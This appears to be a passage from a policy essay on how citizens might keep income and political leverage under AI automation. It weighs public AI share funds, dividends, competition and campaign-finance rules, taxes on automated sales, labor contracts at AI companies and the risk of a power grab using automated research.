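A yearly transfer is the easiest protection to start and to stop. A government can reduce its value without a vote by leaving the payment at $1,000 while prices rise. A constitutional right is much safer while courts are independent, but winning one would take enormous support. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A court could also rule that a very small payment is an adequate income.

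Rich and powerful people also own shares directly, and they would fight a law that confiscated everyone's. A government could avoid this opposition by creating a special kind of share for ordinary citizens and later taking away only those, so citizens' shares are safer if they are identical to everybody else's. But Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments have seized property and revoked rights before, and that until now even the worst regimes have relied on people.

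Owners can also lose assets by selling them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many people sold them cheaply because they needed money. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid transition as a warning because a few oligarchs quickly acquired much of the country's wealth. A government could forbid citizens to sell their AI shares, but someone would have to administer the ban, and a later government could use that control against the owners.

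A benefit also has to survive for a very long time. If the chance of cancellation is 5% a year, it has a 36% chance of lasting twenty years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. At 1% a year, these chances rise to 82% and 61%. Giving people several kinds of protection reduces the danger from an ordinary budget cut, but it helps much less against a ruler who controls the courts and the police and could cancel them all at once.

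### Keeping a political voice

Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for limiting the AI industry's political power. He worries that governments desperate for growth will give AI companies their own, looser rules, making it easier for those companies to buy firms in energy, logistics and other industries. Blocking such purchases would leave a government with other suppliers if one threatened to cut it off. But competing companies may still lobby together against taxes.

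A public stake could also weaken competition policy. As Axios points out, a government that owns shares has a financial reason to help those companies grow. It might hesitate to break up a monopoly whose profits pay for its citizens' dividends. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects to Sanders's bill partly because it would put the government in the boardroom and create perverse incentives. A fund that owned a small part of every large company would have less reason to favour AI firms than one that owned half of each AI firm and nothing else.

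Limits on political spending would address the industry's influence more directly. Sanders told reporters that it is harder to talk to AI executives about public ownership because their companies can spend money against their opponents in elections. But since its *Citizens United* decision in 2010, the US Supreme Court has prevented Congress from limiting what companies spend independently of a candidate's campaign. Congress can still require disclosure or give citizens money to donate. Since 2017, Seattle has offered each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to donate to local candidates. Vouchers would be especially useful to people without wages, although a legislature could cancel them as easily as any other payment.

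AI could also represent people who lack the time or money to represent themselves. Drago and Laine propose aligning an AI agent closely with each user's own judgment and wishes, instead of a company's general idea of what people want. The agent would earn money for its user, and the state would tax the user's income. In politics, similar agents could read proposed laws, notice a cut hidden in a long budget and help thousands of affected people object on the same day.

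These agents would inform citizens better but would not give them anything new to withhold as leverage. Competition could also wipe out their earnings, like the bookkeeper's. Users would need some control over their agents, because otherwise the company that provides an agent could change its advice about the company overnight. An independent group could check for such changes, or users could run open-weight models themselves. Even if agents represent citizens very well, this works only while politicians can lose their jobs for ignoring them.

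### Whether protective countries and firms would fall behind

These protections cost money, and competitors may refuse to pay. A firm that keeps human workers may lose its customers, and a country that pays for a basic income may fall behind its rivals. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* by McInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can keep only social arrangements that let them compete with other states.

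Competition hasn't always favoured inequality, however. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and power became centralised. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and inequality fell. Drago and Laine conclude that societies should deliberately develop technology that makes ordinary people useful. This is good advice as long as such technology exists. If AI working alone becomes better at everything, a country that insists on keeping people involved will be at a disadvantage against countries that don't.

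Foreign competition is a stronger objection to making firms keep workers than to paying people who lose their jobs. Suppose a service costs $100 with human workers and $20 with AI. A firm that has to employ people can't compete with a foreign firm that charges $20. If the government instead allows automation and charges a $30 tax on each sale, customers pay $50, and the $30 can go to people who lost their jobs. The tax doesn't put domestic firms at a disadvantage if foreign firms also pay it when they sell in the country and exports are exempt. Many countries already collect value-added tax this way. Consumers would bear much of the cost of the tax, but they would still pay half as much for the service as before.

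Industry-wide agreements also reduce the disadvantage. The actors' contract applies to the major studios together, so none can undercut the others by replacing its cast. It doesn't bind an independent producer abroad who makes films entirely with AI. Countries could likewise agree on minimum taxes so that companies gain less by moving. The OECD has tried to arrange this for corporate profits, but the tax researcher who commented on Dorrell's article notes that President Trump withdrew the United States.

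These replies work well for firms and reasonably well for most countries, since supporting people need not consume much of a rapidly growing economy. They work less well for rival great powers, because a government can't tax a foreign army to offset the disadvantage of keeping human soldiers, and it may not trust a rival's promise to keep humans in command. Income support could therefore survive strong economic competition while the rules that preserve citizens' military leverage fail.

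### When to act, and what helps against a sudden lead

Governments can set tax rates later, but citizens have to win labor contracts and constitutional rights while they still have bargaining power. A public fund also has to start early because it takes time to grow. If a government saves $1,000 per person each year and earns 5%, it will have about $33,000 per person after twenty years. If it starts ten years later, it will have less than $13,000 per person by the same date.

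Drago and Laine fear that people could become aware of automation and lose their jobs to it within one election cycle, leaving too little time for political change. A legislature could prepare by passing laws that take effect automatically, like the safety nets OpenAI proposed, so that benefits rise as soon as employment falls below a set level, for example. But job losses take time to appear in statistics, and a company using its best AI only for its own research might not cause any. The company could therefore complete a four-month burst of progress before such a law took effect.

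Most of these measures would do little to stop someone who used automated research to seize power. A dividend doesn't narrow the capability gap, and a group that controlled the state could cancel the dividend. Savings might help people resist a new regime for longer by letting them stay away from work without going hungry. But this would only matter if the regime still needed their work, and the regime could try to freeze their accounts.

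Labor protections inside AI companies would be more useful. Researchers could negotiate a contract that required the company to keep people in charge of security and model training, and to give notice before automating the researchers' jobs, which would warn them that a burst might be coming. They would need to win these terms while the company still depended on them. Many also own shares in their employers, so they might prefer getting rich from automation to resisting it.

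Sanders's fund might also help, since it would have votes and board seats at the companies. Its representatives could ask what the internal models can do and object to a dangerous plan before the company carried it out. But the president would appoint all seven members of the fund's commission, with the Senate's consent. A president whose party controlled the Senate could gain enormous influence over every leading AI company at once. Congress could reduce this danger by letting both parties choose members and giving the members long, overlapping terms. It could also let the fund collect dividends without voting, which would protect citizens' income but give up the chance to stop a dangerous plan from inside the company.
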